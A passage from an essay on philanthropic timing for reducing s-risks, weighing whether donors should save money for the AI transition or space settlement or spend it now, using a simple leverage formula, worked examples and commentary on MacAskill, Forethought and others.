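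Over a longer wait, saved money can do less than money spent now. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines investing $10 billion for a century at 7%, which yields $8.68 trillion. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is today, the cost of saving a life there might rise from $5,500 to $7.5 million. The money would grow 868-fold but the cost would grow 1,364-fold, so G would be 0.64, and the fund would save about 1.16 million lives instead of the 1.82 million it could save now.

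Bouchard also argues that poor people would rather have the money now, since they could invest it themselves if they wanted to. Trammell replied that people tend to care too little about their later lives and their descendants, so doing what is best for them and their descendants requires more patience than they would choose. This dispute hardly matters for s-risks, because the beneficiaries are minds that don't exist yet and so can't be given the money now.

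There is no index of the cost of reducing s-risks. In the toy example, leverage was roughly the suffering at stake divided by twice the resources in the contest, so influence becomes more expensive as total spending on the same decision rises. G is 1 if existing rivals' resources grow only as fast as the savings, and less than 1 if new rivals also arrive.

Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Much of this money may not be spent soon, because newly rich donors tend to put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them a tax deduction immediately and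 let them choose the charities later (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who saves by investing in AI companies will therefore own the same assets as many future donors, and both groups' funds will grow together.

### Proposals to hold money back

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that large donors should save their money to spend later. They suggest that someone who takes advanced AI seriously could plausibly expect to multiply their money by 10 to 100. They think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, and not before it. Donors could then hire AI systems in place of scarce human experts, so a charity would no longer need years to build up its staff. Research of all kinds would become cheap, and donors who adapted faster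 than big institutions would find unusually good bargains.

MacAskill and Davidson also discuss the risks of waiting, including that donors may change their minds. One precaution is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. MacAskill's deeper worry is that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour can speed up.

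Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30–50% instead, mainly because the same money may buy less influence later. Suppose you could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the philanthropic funding in your area, but you wait and your money grows tenfold. Other donors' AI shares have also grown tenfold, and those donors have started giving, so your $10 billion is now part of a $1 trillion annual pool. Your share has fallen from 50% to 1%, so G is 0.02. Even if nothing else went wrong, saving would be worthwhile only if later leverage were 50 times higher.

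This calculation is too pessimistic for s-risks, because most of that trillion would go to other causes. New health charities, for example, don't make it harder to persuade a government to protect digital minds. The money would make s-risk work more expensive only if it funded people who oppose the policies s-risk funders support or who compete for the same researchers and officials. Some of it might go to s-risk work itself, which would be good for the world but leave fewer cheap opportunities for savers.

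The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors, as Forethought acknowledges. A billionaire who tried to spend a fortune on s-risks this year would soon run out of people to hire. Most donors to s-risk work give far too little to reach that limit. When the Center for Reducing Suffering was trying to raise $100,000 for one or two researchers, a donor with $50,000 could have covered half.

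MacAskill and Davidson mainly propose saving *for* the AI transition. Fewer people have proposed keeping money until after it. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss how donors might spend money once superintelligence exists, and why wealthy people should consider delegating much of their giving. Many people doubt that there will be anything left to do. Some critics of MacAskill's plan argue that by then humanity will either have lost, or be winning and have more money than it can use. A contributor to *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* similarly expects that extinction or utopia will eventually make money useless.

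In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) turns that view into a spending rule. He assumes that money is worthless after the singularity, his term for the point when AI transforms everything, and that a donor should give equal amounts each year until then. If the singularity is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 10, the donor spreads half the budget over 5 years and the other half over 10, giving 15% of the total in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a wider spread of dates around a median of 7 years, the donor starts at about 20% a year and then gives less.

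The model leaves out investment returns. A reader suggested that funds specialising in AI might earn 50–100% a year, while Dickens usually assumes 5% and argues that investors have probably already priced in a theme that has done well. Over five years, 5% a year multiplies money by 1.3, while 50% multiplies it by 7.6. But a theme popular enough to earn such returns would also make many other donors rich.

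A fund for s-risks would be most useful if the AI transition led to neither extinction nor utopia. For example, several powers might survive the transition, still respect property and not yet have agreed on how to settle space. Money would keep some of its value in such a world, and there would be a great deal of suffering left to prevent. Saving money for use after the transition is mostly a bet on an outcome like this.

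### The three later moments

The formula's inputs differ greatly across the three later moments, and a different input determines the result for each. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Use of the savings | q | s | G | L(later) needed, relative to L(now) | Deciding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations just before interstellar settlement, in 30 years | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 times | q |
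| An encounter with aliens | Unknown | Practically 0 | Unknown | Too large to be realistic | s |
| Conflict between AI systems that have already made commitments | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.7 times | L(later) |
| Research on AI conflict in three years, before such commitments | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 times | L(later) |

For space settlement, the value of saving depends mainly on whether the transition leaves anything to negotiate. If one actor has won permanent control of Earth and has fixed plans for the stars, q is close to zero and no investment return can compensate. If several powers are still competing, q could be much higher than 0.3. The other inputs matter less. With a 2% yearly chance of losing the money, s would be 0.75 after 14 years and 0.18 after 84, so even the longer wait would not make saving hopeless. G would fall sharply once governments realised what was at stake, but savers could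 limit the fall by spending as soon as serious talks looked likely.

The chance that a fund would survive until an encounter with aliens (s) is low enough on its own to rule out saving for one. If a fund had only a one-in-a-million chance of disappearing each year, which would make it far safer than any institution in history, its chance of lasting 200 million years would be about 1 in 10^87. To have an even chance, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 290 million.

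Conflict among mature AI systems might come soon after the transition, so the savings could well last until then. But a charity would have little influence at that point, because superintelligences would have little use for its money or advice unless human owners still gave the orders. Saving looks much better in the last row because the recipients would be researchers and AI developers who can still change how systems bargain. A modest improvement in AI research assistants might justify a three-year wait.

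### Savings may fail where they are needed most

Multiplying average values of q, s and L(later) assumes that they are independent, but they probably aren't, for a reason that comes up in a discussion of a different question. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether preventing human extinction has option value, which is the value of leaving a choice open to our descendants. If settling space would be terrible, wiser descendants might realise this and stay at home.

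Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that the option value of letting our descendants decide whether to settle space is fairly small. To decide against it for moral reasons, our descendants would need good values, a good understanding of what settlement would be like, and enough coordination to stop every group from launching. Descendants who met these conditions would probably settle space in a relatively humane way anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, and those agents would make a worse choice than we would. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9, and option value adds 0.07.

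Money saved for later can help only if someone decent still holds it and the people in power let them use it. In a simple example, a decent future and a harsh future are equally likely, but most of the suffering is in the harsh one, where a saver is much less likely to be able to act.

| | Decent future | Harsh future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering at stake | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| Chance that savings survive and the outcome is open | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
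| Suffering within the savers' reach (the product) | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The average chance is 0.15, as in the first worked example. Multiplying the averages gives 15 units of suffering within reach, but the true figure is 4.6. With G still at 1, saving is worthwhile only if average later leverage is at least about 22 times present leverage, rather than 6.7 times. This assumes that a unit of money prevents the same fraction of the suffering in both futures. If money is only a tenth as effective against hostile rulers, the 4.6 falls to about 3.

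Money spent during the transition can also fail, but unlike money saved until the outcome is settled, it can affect which kind of future arrives. In this example, moving one percentage point of probability from the harsh future to the decent one prevents 1.6 units of suffering on average.

Defenders of saving can reasonably reply that rulers who are indifferent to suffering, rather than malicious, might still respect property and agree to a small concession if someone paid for it. If the savers' chance of being able to act in the harsh future were 0.1 instead of 0.02, the suffering within reach would average 11.8 units. A lot of suffering might also come from conflicts between otherwise decent powers, such as when one side threatens something the other cares about. The objection is therefore strongest if the worst suffering comes from a sadistic dictatorship and weakest if it comes from carelessness.

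### Spending now on later moments

People who think later moments are important can spend money today instead of saving it, by funding work that will still matter when those moments arrive, such as negotiating a clause in a space treaty.

Let r be the chance that such work still has an effect at the later moment, and let L(early) be the suffering that a unit of it then prevents if the outcome is open. Early work beats saving if

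q × r × L(early) > q × s × G × L(later).

Both options need the outcome to be open, so q cancels. Suppose a treaty clause has only a one-in-five chance of surviving until settlement begins, while s is 0.5 and G is 1. Early work then has to be 2.5 times as effective as money spent when settlement begins, or 1.25 times if the price of influence has doubled by then. Early work could easily be that effective, since perhaps one full-time researcher studies the very long-term effects of space governance, and governments may care much more about the subject later. Early work can also raise q. For instance, a temporary ban on interstellar launches would keep the outcome open for everyone, including savers.

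Early work on settlement compares less favourably with spending on the AI transition itself, because q no longer cancels. With q at 0.3 and r at 0.2, early work on settlement has to be about 17 times as effective as work on the transition. Some projects avoid most of this discount because they help in both periods. Limits on how much power one company can hold, or legal protection for digital minds, would matter during the transition and would also influence whoever settles space.

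A good deal of early work needs no saved money at all:

- Laws and treaties can stay in force, or take effect when some threshold is reached, without anyone paying for them again.
- Published research is available for nothing to whoever needs it. This includes draft rules on what owners of star systems may do to the minds living there.
- Developers can build AI systems that don't rule out safe Pareto improvements, or space probes that accept corrections from home. Those features remain after the grant that paid for the research has run out.

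MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention where delegates from countries that verifiably paused AI development would draft treaties on space resources, the rights of digital beings, the protection of democracy and other issues. The convention would have to meet in the brief period before one country gained an irreversible lead. Preparing for it means hiring lawyers and diplomats now, and a fund that only began spending in 2050 would be too late to help.

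Other work does need money later, such as defending a treaty when a powerful company wants to break it, attending the talks when temporary rules come up for renewal, and correcting early proposals that turn out to be mistaken. A donor could pay for the drafting today and set aside a smaller sum for these tasks.

MacAskill seems to favour a similar mixture. Carol N quotes him dividing philanthropy into ordinary giving, investing to give later, and spending now in ways that make it possible to give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the last will often look best. Carol N replies that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary giving, since organisations use today's grants to learn what works and earn the trust they will need. That seems right for a field as small as s-risk research, where money alone could not create an experienced group of experts on space law and digital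 minds in the few months before a negotiation.

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* gives an example of how early spending and saving can work together. It suggests that AI systems could start doing good research on questions such as the rights of digital beings 3–6 months sooner if people prepared now by building tests and training data and teaching managers to direct the AI researchers. Someone would also have to be willing to spend well over $100 million on running those systems once they were ready. That money has to be saved until then, but probably for a few years rather than until people set out for other stars.
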